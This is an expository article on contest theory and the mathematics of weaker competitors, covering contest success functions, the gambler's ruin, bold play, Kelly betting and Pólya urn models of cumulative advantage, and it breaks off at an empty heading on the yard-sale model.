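# Competition when the stronger side usually, but not always, wins: can the weaker side gain resources over time?

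## What does it mean to be stronger and still lose sometimes?

Economists and game theorists define a contest as a situation in which rival parties spend resources for a chance at a prize and cannot recover what they spend. Wars, lawsuits, election campaigns, patent races and sports are examples. In most of them, the party with more money, troops or talent wins more often than its rival, but not every time. Contest theory, which grew out of Gordon Tullock's work from 1967 onwards on competition for political favours, studies how much the parties spend and who gets the prize.

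Calling one side stronger means only that it is more likely to win any single encounter. A win by the weaker side is an upset. The probability of an upset is q, so the stronger side wins with probability p = 1 - q. If the stronger side wins 95% of encounters, q is 5%, and the weaker side can expect about five upsets in a hundred encounters.

A 95% "chance of winning" can mean the chance of winning one encounter, the share of all resources a side can expect to hold, or the chance of final victory, in which one side ends up with everything and the other is ruined, meaning that it has nothing left and cannot continue. These can be very different numbers. Suppose each side starts with two units, the loser of each encounter gives one unit to the winner, and the stronger side wins each encounter with probability 95%. The weaker side has a 5% chance of winning the first encounter, and its expected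 holdings afterward are 1.1 of the four units, or 27.5%. Its chance of final victory is about 0.3%. Over two encounters, it wins both with probability 0.25% and loses both with probability 90.25%. If each side wins one, they are back where they began, so the odds against its final victory are 90.25 to 0.25, or 361 to 1.

The 1.1 units are an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The expected change in a side's resources in one round is its drift, and here the weaker side's drift is 0.05 × 1 - 0.95 × 1 = -0.9 units. Drift depends on the stakes as much as on q. If an upset brought in 30 units and a defeat still cost one, the same 5% would give a drift of 0.05 × 30 - 0.95 × 1 = +0.55, and the side that loses nineteen times out of twenty would grow richer on average. (It might still be ruined before its first upset, a risk that the gambler's ruin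 formula measures for equal stakes.)

### From effort to a probability

So far we have assumed the 95% chance of winning. Contest theorists derive such probabilities from a contest success function, which Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, defines as a formula that calculates each player's probability of winning from all players' efforts. Effort means the resources a side spends on the contest, not everything it owns. A side's probability of winning rises with its own effort and falls with its rival's. Two versions of the function are the most common in the literature.

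The ratio form, which Tullock used, is

p = λx^γ / (λx^γ + y^γ)

where x is the stronger side's effort and y the weaker side's. The skill ratio λ gives the stronger side's odds of winning when both put in the same amount. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* interpret it as a relative measure of fighting skill "or some other advantage", such as a defender's position. The exponent γ is decisiveness: how strongly a lead in effort raises the probability of winning.

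Even when both sides' resources stay the same, the richer side's chance of winning depends heavily on decisiveness (γ). Suppose the richer side puts in two units and the poorer side one, with equal skill (λ = 1). At γ = 1, the odds are 2 to 1 and the richer side wins 67% of the time. At γ = 3, the odds are 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1, and it wins 89% of the time. At γ = 5, they are 32 to 1 and it wins 97% of the time.

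A larger effort can lose if performance also depends on chance. In one derivation of the ratio form, each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock, and the better performance wins. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that the ratio form follows exactly when the shocks have a particular distribution. A higher γ then means less noise. As γ approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery that ignores effort, and as γ grows without limit, the larger effort is certain to win. Between these extremes, the larger effort is more likely to win but can still lose.

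The difference form is a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-γ(x - y)))

Only the gap between the two efforts matters in it. As Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, point out, multiplying both efforts by the same number leaves the ratio form unchanged, while adding the same amount to both leaves the difference form unchanged. Set γ to 0.04 in the difference form. Two units against one then give the larger side 51%, and 200 against 100 give it 98%, where the ratio form with γ = 1 and λ = 1 gives 67% both times. Now add 1,000 units to each side of the second contest. The difference form still gives 98%, but the ratio form drops to 52%. (The two γ's are not on the same scale, so a value from one form means nothing in the other.)

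The forms differ most when one side puts in nothing. Under the ratio form, that side is certain to lose to any positive effort. Under the difference form, again with γ = 0.04, a side that puts in nothing against 100 units still wins 1.8% of the time. If both sides put in nothing, the ratio form is undefined, and theorists usually give each side a one-half chance of winning, as *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) does. But according to the lecture notes, a pure lottery may be the wrong assumption there, and the function still has a jump at that point.

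One way to soften the ratio form is to add a constant, called a headstart, to each side's term. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, gives an axiomatic basis for this. With a headstart of one unit each and γ = 1, a side that puts in nothing against nine units wins one time in eleven. Another modification, which the 2026 paper on multi-battle contests allows for, mixes the function with a fair coin toss. If a coin decides one encounter in ten, the weaker side wins at least 5% of the time, however much each side puts in.

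### The same 95% from different causes

A side that wins 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1. In the ratio form, those odds can come from skill, resources or decisiveness. Suppose the two sides hold 60 units of resources between them and commit all 60 to every encounter. The table shows three ways to reach 95%, and how the stronger side's chance of winning changes when some resources move from one side to the other.

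| Main source of the 95% | Holdings, stronger : weaker | λ | γ | After 10 units pass to the weaker side | After 3 units pass to the stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 30 : 30 | 19 | 1 | 90.5% | 95.9% |
| Resources | 57 : 3 | 1 | 1 | 78.3% | 100% |
| Decisiveness | 40 : 20 | 1 | 4.25 | 50% | 98.1% |

When the stronger side's advantage is skill, gaining resources helps the weaker side little, because it would need 57 of the 60 units to reach an even chance. When the stronger side is merely richer, every unit that changes hands matters, but the poorer side starts with so little that losing three units eliminates it. High decisiveness magnifies a modest lead in resources, so the weaker side needs to gain only ten units to draw level. Its chances also fall quickly when it loses resources, and a loss of three units cuts the upset probability from 5% to 1.9%.

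You can't tell from a record of wins and losses which of these is at work. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguin-Toft examined 200 wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 2003 and found that the materially stronger actor won 71.5%. That rate fell from 88.2% in 1800–49 to 48.8% in 1950–99. So in the later period, the actor with more material power was on average slightly the weaker side in the sense used above, as 48.8% corresponds to 21 wins in 43 wars.

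We can't infer a value of γ from these numbers because of how Arreguin-Toft measures power. He multiplies population by armed forces, halves the strong actor's figure because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and counts a war as asymmetric if the remaining ratio is at least 5 to 1. A country with about 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its troops would qualify. This measures what a side owns, but the contest success function uses what it spends on this particular war. A fall in the stronger side's winning rate could reflect lower decisiveness, greater skill on the poorer side, or rich countries committing less.

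### A chance of everything, or a share of it

The p in these formulas can stand for either the probability that a side takes the whole prize or the proportion of the prize it receives, as Hirshleifer (1989) notes in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. The same equation can describe two firms that split a market 95 to 5 and two armies that fight for a province at odds of 19 to 1.

For a side that cares only about expected value, the readings are interchangeable, because 5% of 100 units and a 5% chance of 100 units are both worth five units. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, tested whether people treat them alike. Subjects competed for 100 experimental francs. In some contests, one subject won all the francs in a lottery, with each subject's chance proportional to performance. In others, the francs were divided in the same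 proportions. The theory predicts the same effort under both rules, 34.6 when random noise in performance is low. Subjects typically spent more than predicted under both rules. They spent more in the lotteries than when the francs were divided, and their payoffs in the lotteries were lower and more unequal.

Whether p is a probability or a share also determines whether a side can be ruined, meaning left with nothing. Suppose the prize in each round is everything both sides hold. If p is a probability, one round ruins somebody, but if p is a share, the weaker side always keeps something, provided it puts in some effort. With equal skill and γ = 2, a side that starts with 10% of the total and commits all it has each time holds 1.2% after one division and about 0.015% after two. Because its holdings never reach zero, a later change in skill or decisiveness could still let them grow again.

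### How much each side puts in

The table covers only the case where both sides commit everything they have. Usually each side chooses how much to commit, and its best choice depends on the other's. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose two equally skilled sides compete for an outside prize of 100 units under the ratio form with γ = 1, with effort measured in the same units as the prize. A side's expected payoff is its probability of winning times 100, minus its effort. If both put in 25, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 25. If one side alone raised its effort to 30, it would win 54.5% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 24.5. If it cut its effort to 20 instead, it would win 44.4% of the time and expect 24.4. Neither side can do better by changing only its own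 effort, so 25 each is a Nash equilibrium.

Now give the stronger side a skill ratio of 19. Each side raises its effort until one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. For a prize b those conditions are

λyb / (λx + y)² = 1 for the stronger side, and λxb / (λx + y)² = 1 for the weaker.

The two left-hand sides can be equal only if x = y, and substituting back gives an effort of λb / (1 + λ)² for each side, which is the solution in the lecture notes. With λ = 19 and b = 100, each side's effort is 4.75 units. The stronger side wins 95% of the time and nets 90.25 units on average. The weaker side wins 5% of the time, which is worth 5 units on average, and nets 0.25 after subtracting its effort.

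The weaker side gains an average of a quarter of a unit per contest, because the prize comes from outside rather than from the loser's holdings. The stronger side gains more on average, so the weaker side still falls further behind with each round. Each side's total wealth does not affect the solution as long as both have enough to cover their effort. This leads to what economists call the paradox of power, in which a much poorer side may do as well as a rich one.

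### Hirshleifer's case for the difference form

Hirshleifer thought that economists had adopted the ratio form without considering the alternative. He objected mainly that it rules out both peace and one-sided surrender as equilibria, although countries do live in peace and some do surrender. If both sides put in nothing and split the prize, either one can raise its share from 50% to 100% by committing the smallest amount. Nor can one side give up while the other stays armed, because the armed side would always do better to cut its effort towards zero, and the other side would then gain by resisting again.

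The difference form allows an outcome where neither side puts in effort and one where only one side does. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, γ is 0.04 and each side values the prize at 100. The first unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth about one unit, so neither side gains by starting and each gets 50 on average. In another example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other still values it at 100. The first side puts in 65.8 units of effort and the second puts in none. The second side still gets 6.7% of the prize on average, and any effort it made would be greater than the resulting gain.

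Hirshleifer argued that a side that doesn't resist can still keep something, because the victor must spend resources to find and extract all the spoils. He expected the ratio form to fit near-ideal conditions, with an undifferentiated battlefield, full information and weapons that don't lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to fit contests where there are refuges, information is imperfect and victors get tired or distracted.

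He also argued that in war, extra effort helps most when it takes a force from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The difference form matches this, because its chance of winning rises fastest exactly at equality. In the ratio form, the chance rises fastest while the side is still smaller than its opponent. With equal skill, γ = 3 and an opponent at 100 units, that point is at about 79 units, where the side wins a third of the time.

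When each unit of effort has a constant cost and the two sides value the prize differently, the difference form has no equilibrium in which both choose a definite positive effort. If the valuations differ only moderately, at least one side has to randomise. Garfinkel and Skaperdas say researchers have used the difference form less because several standard models lack equilibria with definite efforts. Some of the contrast with the ratio form may also depend on how the difference form is constructed, since *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) describes a family of difference forms that can be unaffected by scale, just as the ratio form is.

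Data have not helped much in choosing between the logistic and ratio forms. Jia and colleagues note that the logistic form becomes the ratio form if effort is measured by its logarithm. Effort is also hard to observe, so researchers substitute troop numbers, casualties or money. But the choice matters a good deal for a weaker side that might stop resisting. In Hirshleifer's second example, that side keeps 6.7% of the prize under the logistic form, whereas it would keep nothing under the ratio form.

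## Does a small chance of winning each round add up to a gain?

Whether occasional wins add up to a gain depends on what each win brings in and what each defeat costs. To isolate that effect, suppose the upset probability q stays the same in every round, however rich or poor the weaker side becomes. (In many contests winnings raise q, which can change the result completely.) A win brings the weaker side G units and a defeat costs it L units, so its drift is

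drift = qG - (1 - q)L

The weaker side breaks even when G/L equals (1 - q)/q, where q is its chance of winning a round, G is what it gains from a win, and L is everything it loses from a defeat, including any penalty after detection. At q = 5%, G must be 0.95/0.05 = 19 times L. At q = 20% it must be 4 times L, and at q = 45%, 1.22 times.

If the loser hands the winner a fixed stake, G and L are equal and the drift is -(1 - 2q) times the stake. On average, the weaker side then loses 90% of its stake at q = 5% and 10% at q = 45%. Because the drift is negative in every round, the weaker side cannot expect a gain, however many rounds it plays or however it varies its stakes. It may care more about its chance of final victory, though, which depends on the size of the stakes.

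### The gambler's ruin formula

Pascal and Fermat worked out the chance of final victory in the seventeenth century, in a problem that mathematicians call the gambler's ruin. Two sides own N units between them, the loser of each round gives the winner one unit, and they continue until one side has everything. Let V(x) be the weaker side's chance of final victory when it holds x units. After one round it holds x + 1 units with probability q or x - 1 with probability p, and the contest starts again from there. So

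V(x) = qV(x + 1) + pV(x - 1)

Because p + q = 1, we can write the left side as qV(x) + pV(x) and rearrange:

V(x + 1) - V(x) = (p/q) × [V(x) - V(x - 1)]

Each further unit adds p/q times as much to the chance of victory as the unit before it. A side with nothing has no chance, so V(0) = 0, and a side with everything has already won, so V(N) = 1. The increments form a geometric series that must add up to 1, and summing the first x of them gives the formula that Sigman (2009) derives in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*:

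V(x) = ((p/q)^x - 1) / ((p/q)^N - 1)

When p = q, every unit adds the same amount and V(x) is simply x/N.

If q = 45% and each side starts with 10 of the 20 units, then p/q is 11/9, and V(10) = (7.44 - 1)/(55.3 - 1), or 0.12. The weaker side wins nine encounters for every eleven it loses, but it wins all 20 units only about one time in eight. If q is 5% and the starting holdings are the same, its chance is about one in six trillion.

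LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin* retells Abraham de Moivre's 1711 argument for the formula. Each side stacks its units as counters, and in each round the loser's top counter moves to the top of the winner's pile. The weaker side's bottom counter has a nominal value of p/q, the next one (p/q)², and so on up its pile. The sequence then continues from the top of the stronger side's pile down to its bottom. The stronger side's top counter is therefore always worth p/q times the weaker side's, which makes up for the difference in their chances. The contest is fair in nominal values, so the weaker side's chance of final victory times what it would gain equals its chance of ruin times what it would lose. Solving for the chance of victory gives the same formula.

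More resources help the weaker side little when the stakes are small. Suppose q is still 45% and the stronger side still has 10 units, but the weaker side has unlimited funds. The weaker side ruins its opponent if it ever gets 10 wins ahead. The probability of this is (q/p)^10, or 13%, barely above the 12% it had with 10 units. Otherwise, its losses keep growing indefinitely.

### Few large encounters or many small ones

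If the two sides play for five units at a time instead of one, each holds only two stakes, so x = 2 and N = 4 in the formula. The weaker side's chance of final victory rises to 0.40. If each side stakes all ten units at once, that chance is 0.45, the same as its chance of winning one encounter.

| Stake per round | Weaker side's chance of taking everything | Expected number of rounds | Total the weaker side expects to stake |
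|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 76 | 76 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 23 | 46 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1 | 10 |

The last column explains the second. The weaker side loses an average of 10% of everything it stakes, and with small stakes it risks the same units repeatedly. At one unit a round, it stakes an average of 76 units in total, so on average it loses 7.6 of its 10 units and keeps 2.4, or 12% of the 20. In a single encounter for ten units, it stakes only 10 and loses an average of one.

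The weaker side is also less likely to come out ahead by luck over many small rounds. If we ignore ruin, its average loss after n one-unit rounds is 0.1n. The standard deviation of its result, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is about √n. After 25 rounds, the average loss is 2.5 units and the standard deviation is 5, so a modest run of luck can still put the weaker side ahead. After 400 rounds, the average loss is 40 units and the standard deviation is only 20.

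LibreTexts' *Timid Play* compares a gambler who bets one dollar a game with one who bets two. It proves that doubling a constant stake always raises the chance of reaching a target if each game is unfavourable, and always lowers it if each game is favourable. So the stronger side should prefer a long series of small encounters, and the weaker side should prefer fewer, larger ones.

### Bold play

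The weaker side can vary its stakes. In 1965 Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that it can do no better than bold play, which means staking everything it has each round, or just enough to reach its target if that is less. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) states the result for a side that wins each round with the same probability, below one half, and gains or loses the amount it staked. The side can stake any part of its fortune, and its only aim is to maximise its chance of eventually reaching a fixed target. The theorem also covers bets in which the side gains more from a win than it loses from a defeat, as long as it loses on average.

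Suppose the weaker side has 5 of the 20 units and q is 45%. Under bold play it needs two wins in a row, from 5 to 10 and from 10 to 20, so its chance of gaining all 20 is 0.45², or about 20%. With stakes of one unit, the chance would be about 3%. Random's *Optimal Strategies*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, shows that in an unfavourable game the chance of reaching a target never exceeds current holdings divided by the target, so no strategy could raise the weaker side's chance above 25%.

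Bold play is not the only optimal strategy. With nine of the 20 units, a bold player stakes all nine. Siegrist (2025), in *Statistics and Gambling, Part 2*, describes an alternative, which here means first staking just one unit to reach ten. If that fails, the player keeps staking whatever it needs to reach ten, or everything if it has too little. Once at ten, it stakes all ten. Both strategies succeed 39% of the time, so a small first stake isn't necessarily a mistake, provided the player is ready to raise it later.

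Limits on the stakes can make bold play worse than other strategies. Suppose the target is 100 units, no stake can exceed 30, and the weaker side has 49. Under bold play it stakes 30. If it loses, it has 19 left, and three straight wins take it to 38, 68 and 98, so it needs a fourth. If it stakes 29 instead and loses, it has 20 left, and three straight wins take it to 40, 70 and 100. When upsets are rare enough, needing one fewer win outweighs any other difference between the two stakes. Schweinsberg gives a general version of this argument and adds that bold play can also fall short of the best strategy if the probability of winning depends on current holdings.

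A more serious limit is that the weaker side can't set the stakes alone in most contests. Fechner (2018), in *New inequalities for probability functions in the two-person red-and-black game*, studies a game in which each side chooses its own stake, the winner takes the loser's stake, and the probability of winning depends on both stakes. Under certain conditions on that probability, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the weaker side stakes everything it has each round and the other side stakes one unit.

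One rule that meets the conditions of Chen and Hsiau's earlier version of the game sets the weaker side's chance of winning a round at 0.9 times its share of the total stake. Equal stakes give it a 45% chance, as before, so if each side has 10 units and stakes them all in one round, the weaker side has a 45% chance of final victory. But if the stronger side stakes only one unit at a time while the weaker side stakes all it has, the weaker side must win ten rounds in a row. Its chance of winning the first is 82%, because it stakes ten units against one, but a single defeat ruins it. Its chance of final victory is 0.9^10 × 10/20, or 17%. This is higher than the 12% it would have if it also staked one unit a round, but far below 45%. The weaker side gets its best odds only if the stronger side agrees to stake everything in one round, or can't avoid doing so.

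The stronger side might agree because it is short of time. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, consider a gambler who wins 60% of rounds and wants to turn 100 dollars into 200. One-dollar bets make success almost certain but take 500 rounds on average. Staking everything at once takes one round but succeeds only 60% of the time. Betting about a tenth of current holdings each time succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes 45 rounds on average. A stronger side in a hurry can therefore finish much sooner at almost no risk, so it would gamble on one large encounter only under great time pressure.

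### Ruin despite positive drift

In the earlier example, the weaker side gains 30 units from an upset and loses one in a defeat, so at q = 5% its drift is +0.55 units a round. But if it starts with 10 units, it has a probability of 0.95^10, or about 0.60, of losing all of the first ten rounds. If that happens, it is ruined and can't collect the later wins that made the drift positive.

An early win doesn't remove the danger for good. Let u be the probability that the side ever falls one unit below where it is now, assuming its opponent can always pay. It falls immediately with probability 0.95. With probability 0.05 it first gains 30 units, and must then fall 31, one at a time, each with probability u. So

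u = 0.95 + 0.05u^31

The solution below 1 is u = 0.9686. A side with 10 units is ruined if it falls by one unit ten times, which has probability u^10, or 73%. In the other 27% of cases it grows without limit. The chance of ruin is 53% with 20 units and 4% with 100. So an opportunity that is good on average may help only a side with enough resources to survive a long series of defeats, which a poor weaker side usually lacks.

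In *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk*, Whelan (2025) studies how the risk of ruin changes when wins become larger and rarer but the expected gain per round stays the same. In his example, an investor starts with 100 units, risks one each round, and stops on reaching 300 or losing everything. The expected gain is 0.01 units a round. The probability of ruin is 13% if a win pays one unit, 34% if it pays two, and 64% if it pays 20.

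With an expected loss of 0.01 units a round, the effect reverses. The probability of ruin is 98% when a win brings one unit and 71% when it brings 20. Rare, large wins make the result of each round more variable, much as larger stakes do. This hurts a side that would otherwise grow steadily, but it helps one that would otherwise decline steadily, because the contest may end before the expected losses have had much effect. A weaker side that loses on average therefore does better with large gains from rare upsets than with small gains from frequent ones, even if the average is no better.

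### Staking a share of wealth

A side can avoid losing everything to a run of defeats by staking a fixed fraction of its wealth each round, so that it risks less as it gets poorer. If the weaker side stakes 10% of its wealth in the 30-to-1 game, an upset multiplies its wealth by 4 and a defeat multiplies it by 0.9. The expected multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1.055, so expected wealth grows by 5.5% a round.

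Typical wealth shrinks, however. In 20 rounds the side averages one upset and 19 defeats, which in any order leave it with about half of its starting wealth (4 × 0.9^19 ≈ 0.54). Over 100 rounds, expected wealth grows to about 211 times the starting amount because a few very lucky sides gain so much, but the median outcome, with five upsets, is a loss of more than 95%. Only about 13% of sides end with more than they began with, because that takes at least eight upsets.

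Because wealth multiplies, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. If s is the fraction staked and each unit staked wins G or loses one, the growth rate per round is

g(s) = q ln(1 + Gs) + (1 - q) ln(1 - s)

*Optimal Betting* (2025) derives the rule by writing the logarithm of wealth as a sum of independent terms, one for each round. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches g(s) over many rounds. At s = 10%, g(s) = 0.05 × ln 4 + 0.95 × ln 0.9 ≈ -0.031, so typical wealth shrinks by about 3% a round.

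To find the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest, set the derivative of g to zero:

qG / (1 + Gs) = (1 - q) / (1 - s)

Multiplying out and solving for s gives

s* = (qG - (1 - q)) / G

This is the Kelly fraction, named after John Kelly, a Bell Labs researcher who published the idea in 1956. The numerator is the drift per unit staked. In the 30-to-1 game, s* is 0.55/30, or about 1.8%. At that stake, typical wealth grows by 0.43% a round and doubles in about 160 rounds. Ten defeats in a row ruined the side that staked one of its 10 units each time, but they would leave a side that staked s* of its current wealth with 83% of what it started with.

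Growth slows as the stake rises above the Kelly fraction, and eventually turns negative. *On Pareto theory of circulation of elites* (2014) proves that, for favourable even-money bets, staking more than a certain threshold makes ruin almost certain. For the 30-to-1 game, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 4.2% of wealth. A side with 10 units that can't stake less than one must stake at least 10%, well above that threshold. It would need 55 units for a one-unit stake to match the Kelly fraction.

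A side that stakes only a fraction of its wealth each round never reaches zero, but it can be left with too little to compete. *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024) gives the example of a bettor who has a 75% chance of winning each round and stakes half of current wealth. If the bettor loses the first three rounds, an eighth of the starting amount remains, which an investigator with a limited budget might well regard as ruin.

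A side that instead wanted to maximise its expected wealth would stake everything every round, because each unit staked has a positive expected gain. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) makes this point about a slightly favourable coin toss. In the 30-to-1 game, staking everything would increase expected wealth by 55% a round, but it would ruin the side in the first round 95% of the time. Betting the Kelly fraction gives up most of this expected growth. However, according to *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016), a side that bets this way will, with probability one, eventually have more wealth than under any other fixed betting rule, by an ever larger factor.

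That result assumes that the odds stay the same and the contest can go on forever. Ekhad and Zeilberger note that Kelly also assumed infinitely divisible money and an infinitely wealthy opponent. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) calls the assumptions considerably unrealistic, though bettors still use the rule widely, often in modified form.

Not knowing q is perhaps the most serious problem for a weaker side, because it sees so few upsets. Suppose it stakes 1.8% of its wealth each round because it believes q is 5%. If q is really 4%, its wealth doesn't grow in the long run, and if q is 3%, its wealth shrinks by about 0.5% a round. Over 100 rounds, a q of 5% produces only two more upsets on average than a q of 3%, so the side could easily lose wealth for a long time before it had good evidence of its mistake.

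None of this helps when the drift is negative. The formula for s* then gives a negative number, which would mean betting on the other side. If that isn't possible, the best stake is zero. A side with negative drift should take large risks only if it must reach a target, which is the situation bold play suits. The Kelly strategy is the opposite partly because it suits a side with positive drift that wants to keep growing and should therefore take small risks.

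### When resources arrive from outside

So far, the weaker side has won units only from its opponent and has lost units with every defeat. But two firms in a growing market can compete for new customers without either losing the ones it has. Suppose the winner of each round receives one unit from outside and the loser keeps what it has. The weaker side then gains q units per round on average, which is positive however small q is, and it can't be ruined.

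The weaker side's share of the total can fall even as its holdings grow. Say each side starts with 10 units and q is 5%. After 100 rounds, the weaker side can expect 15 units and the stronger side 105, so the weaker side's expected share falls from 50% to 12.5%. After 1,000 rounds, it can expect 60 units out of 1,020, or 5.9%. That is six times what it started with, but the expected gap between the two sides has grown from zero to 900 units.

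By the law of large numbers, the weaker side wins close to 5% of a long series of prizes. The starting amounts matter less as the total grows, so in the long run its share settles at q. A weaker side that begins with less than 5% therefore gains in relative terms as well. If it starts with one unit out of 100, it can expect to hold 51 out of 1,100 after 1,000 rounds, or 4.6%. Its share stops rising at 5% unless something raises its chance of winning.

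The share settles at q only if competing uses up no resources. In the previous section's contest for an outside prize, the weaker side also won 5% of the time, but after subtracting the effort it spent, it netted only 0.25 units on average, against 90.25 for the stronger side. If the two sides repeat that contest and save what they net, the weaker side's share settles at 0.25/90.5, or about 0.3%. Losing another 0.3 units per contest would more than wipe out the weaker side's gain but barely reduce the stronger side's.

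## What happens when winnings raise the chance of winning again?

A weaker side with a fixed 5% chance of winning each new unit ends up with about 5% of all units. In many contests, however, the resources a side already holds raise its chance of winning more. A firm can spend its profits on advertising, and a politician can use one office to campaign for the next. This is called cumulative advantage, or the rich-get-richer effect.

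The oldest model of it is an urn that Eggenberger and Pólya described in 1923. The urn holds balls of two colours. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so each draw makes that colour more likely next time. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions*, add a difference in skill. One new unit arrives each round, and the more skilled side gets it with probability

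λX / (λX + Y)

where X is what the more skilled side holds and Y is what the less skilled side holds. This is the ratio form with γ = 1, except that holdings take the place of effort and neither side uses them up. Jiang and colleagues compare it with a contest without cumulative advantage, in which the more skilled side wins each unit with probability λ/(λ + 1), whatever the two sides hold.

In the earlier example, where each side starts with 10 units and the weaker side has a fixed 5% chance of winning each round, the weaker side holds 60 units on average after 1,000 rounds. With cumulative advantage and λ = 19, its chance of winning the first unit is still 5%, but it holds only about 13 units on average after 1,000 rounds, because each unit the stronger side wins lowers the weaker side's chance of winning the next one. By then, that chance is below 0.1%.

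A much smaller difference in skill has the same effect in the long run. Each unit the more skilled side holds attracts new units at λ times the rate of its rival's units, so the more skilled side's holdings, X, grow roughly in proportion to Y^λ, where Y is its rival's holdings. For any λ above 1, the less skilled side's share of the total tends to zero, even though its holdings keep growing. Without cumulative advantage, its share would settle at 47.6% when λ = 1.1.

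### How long the less skilled side can lead

The more skilled side can take a very long time to recover from early bad luck, though. Suppose λ is 1.1 and the more skilled side has 10 units to its rival's 20. Its smaller resources make it the weaker side for now, with only a 35% chance of winning the next unit. Without cumulative advantage, it would gain on its rival by 0.048 units a round on average and catch up in about 210 rounds. With cumulative advantage, its holdings grow only 1.1 times as fast as its rival's in percentage terms. To draw level, it must double its holdings relative to its rival's, which takes until the rival's holdings have multiplied by 2^10, or 1,024. This typically happens after some 41,000 rounds, when each side has about 20,000 units.

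Jiang and colleagues measure the length of a contest by the time of the last tie, after which one side leads forever. They prove that the more skilled side is certain to take that lead. They also prove that, with cumulative advantage, the probability of a tie in round t or later eventually falls no faster than t^(-(λ - 1)X₀), where X₀ is the more skilled side's starting number of units. At λ = 1.1 and X₀ = 1, this lower bound is proportional to t^(-0.1), so multiplying t by 1,024 only halves it.

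Without cumulative advantage and with equal starting holdings, the probability of a tie in round t or later falls at least as fast as (4λ/(1 + λ)²)^(t/2), which halves about every 611 rounds. (The paper prints the exponent as t, which would halve the expression every 305 rounds, but the exponent should be t/2 because each side has won t/2 rounds when they tie in round t.) If both sides start with one unit, the chance of a tie in round 10,000 or later is about two in a million without cumulative advantage and at least 10% with it. For round one million or later, the chance with cumulative advantage is at least 6%.

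In one of the paper's simulations at λ = 1.1, the more skilled side trailed for a long time and took the lead for good only after 69,426 rounds. With the same random numbers and λ = 1.2, it won quickly. In long contests like the first, the less skilled side is ahead most of the time, and the lead doesn't change often. After each tie, the chance of another is at most 2/(1 + λ), or 95% at λ = 1.1, which is also the chance without cumulative advantage.

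More starting resources help the more skilled side a great deal. If it starts with 10 units instead of one, the lower bound is proportional to 1/t. The less skilled side's starting resources have much less effect on how fast the probability falls.

So the less skilled side can gain more than its rival for thousands of rounds, but only if it gets lucky early, and the gain in its share is temporary. Whether this matters depends on when the contest ends. Jiang and colleagues point out that the more skilled side may burn out while it trails, and so never win.

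### When early luck is permanent

Two equally skilled sides would keep exchanging the lead forever without cumulative advantage, but with it, one side is certain to take a permanent lead eventually. If each starts with one unit, the chance of a tie in round t or later is about 0.8/√t. At round 10,000 this is 0.8%, less than a tenth of the chance when λ = 1.1. A slight difference in skill makes long contests more likely because it slowly reverses the less skilled side's early leads. Between equals, there is no difference in skill to reverse an early lead.

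The two sides' shares also settle, but at a level that depends on luck. Each side's long-run share follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting holdings. If each side starts with one unit, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If each starts with 10, the share ends up between about 29% and 71% in 95% of cases, because the first few wins change the odds less.

Suppose one side has won the first unit, so that it holds two and its rival holds one. The beta distribution then gives the poorer side's long-run share v a density of 2(1 - v), and the probability that v exceeds one half is

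∫ 2(1 - v) dv from ½ to 1 = (½)² = ¼

A single win has raised the other side's chance of leading forever from one half to three quarters, leaving the poorer side with a one-quarter chance. The poorer side's expected share is still one third, because its chance of winning each unit equals its current share. Jiang and colleagues remark in passing that the poorer side's chance of becoming the final leader equals its starting share, which would be one third here, but that figure is its expected share.

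### Weaker and stronger feedback

Holdings can also affect the chance of winning more or less than they do at γ = 1. In *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016), the more skilled side wins each unit with probability λX^γ/(λX^γ + Y^γ), where X is its holdings and Y is the other side's. If γ is below 1, X/Y approaches λ^(1/(1 - γ)). The table gives the less skilled side's long-run share for a small and a large difference in skill.

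| Decisiveness of holdings (γ) | Less skilled side's share, λ = 1.1 | Less skilled side's share, λ = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 45.2% | 0.3% |
| 1 | tends to 0 | tends to 0 |
| 2 | tends to 0 or 100% | tends to 0 or 100% |

When γ is above 1, one side wins all but a finite number of the units that ever arrive, leaving the other with almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues note that the winner can be the less skilled side. Suppose γ = 2, λ = 1.1 and each side starts with one unit. The less skilled side has a 48% chance of winning the first unit. Its chance rises to 78% for the second unit if it won the first, and to 89% for the third if it won both. Multiplying all such chances together gives a 24% probability that it wins every unit forever. At γ = 1, this probability is zero. In this model, a less skilled side can keep a lead for good only when γ is above 1.

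### The yard-sale model

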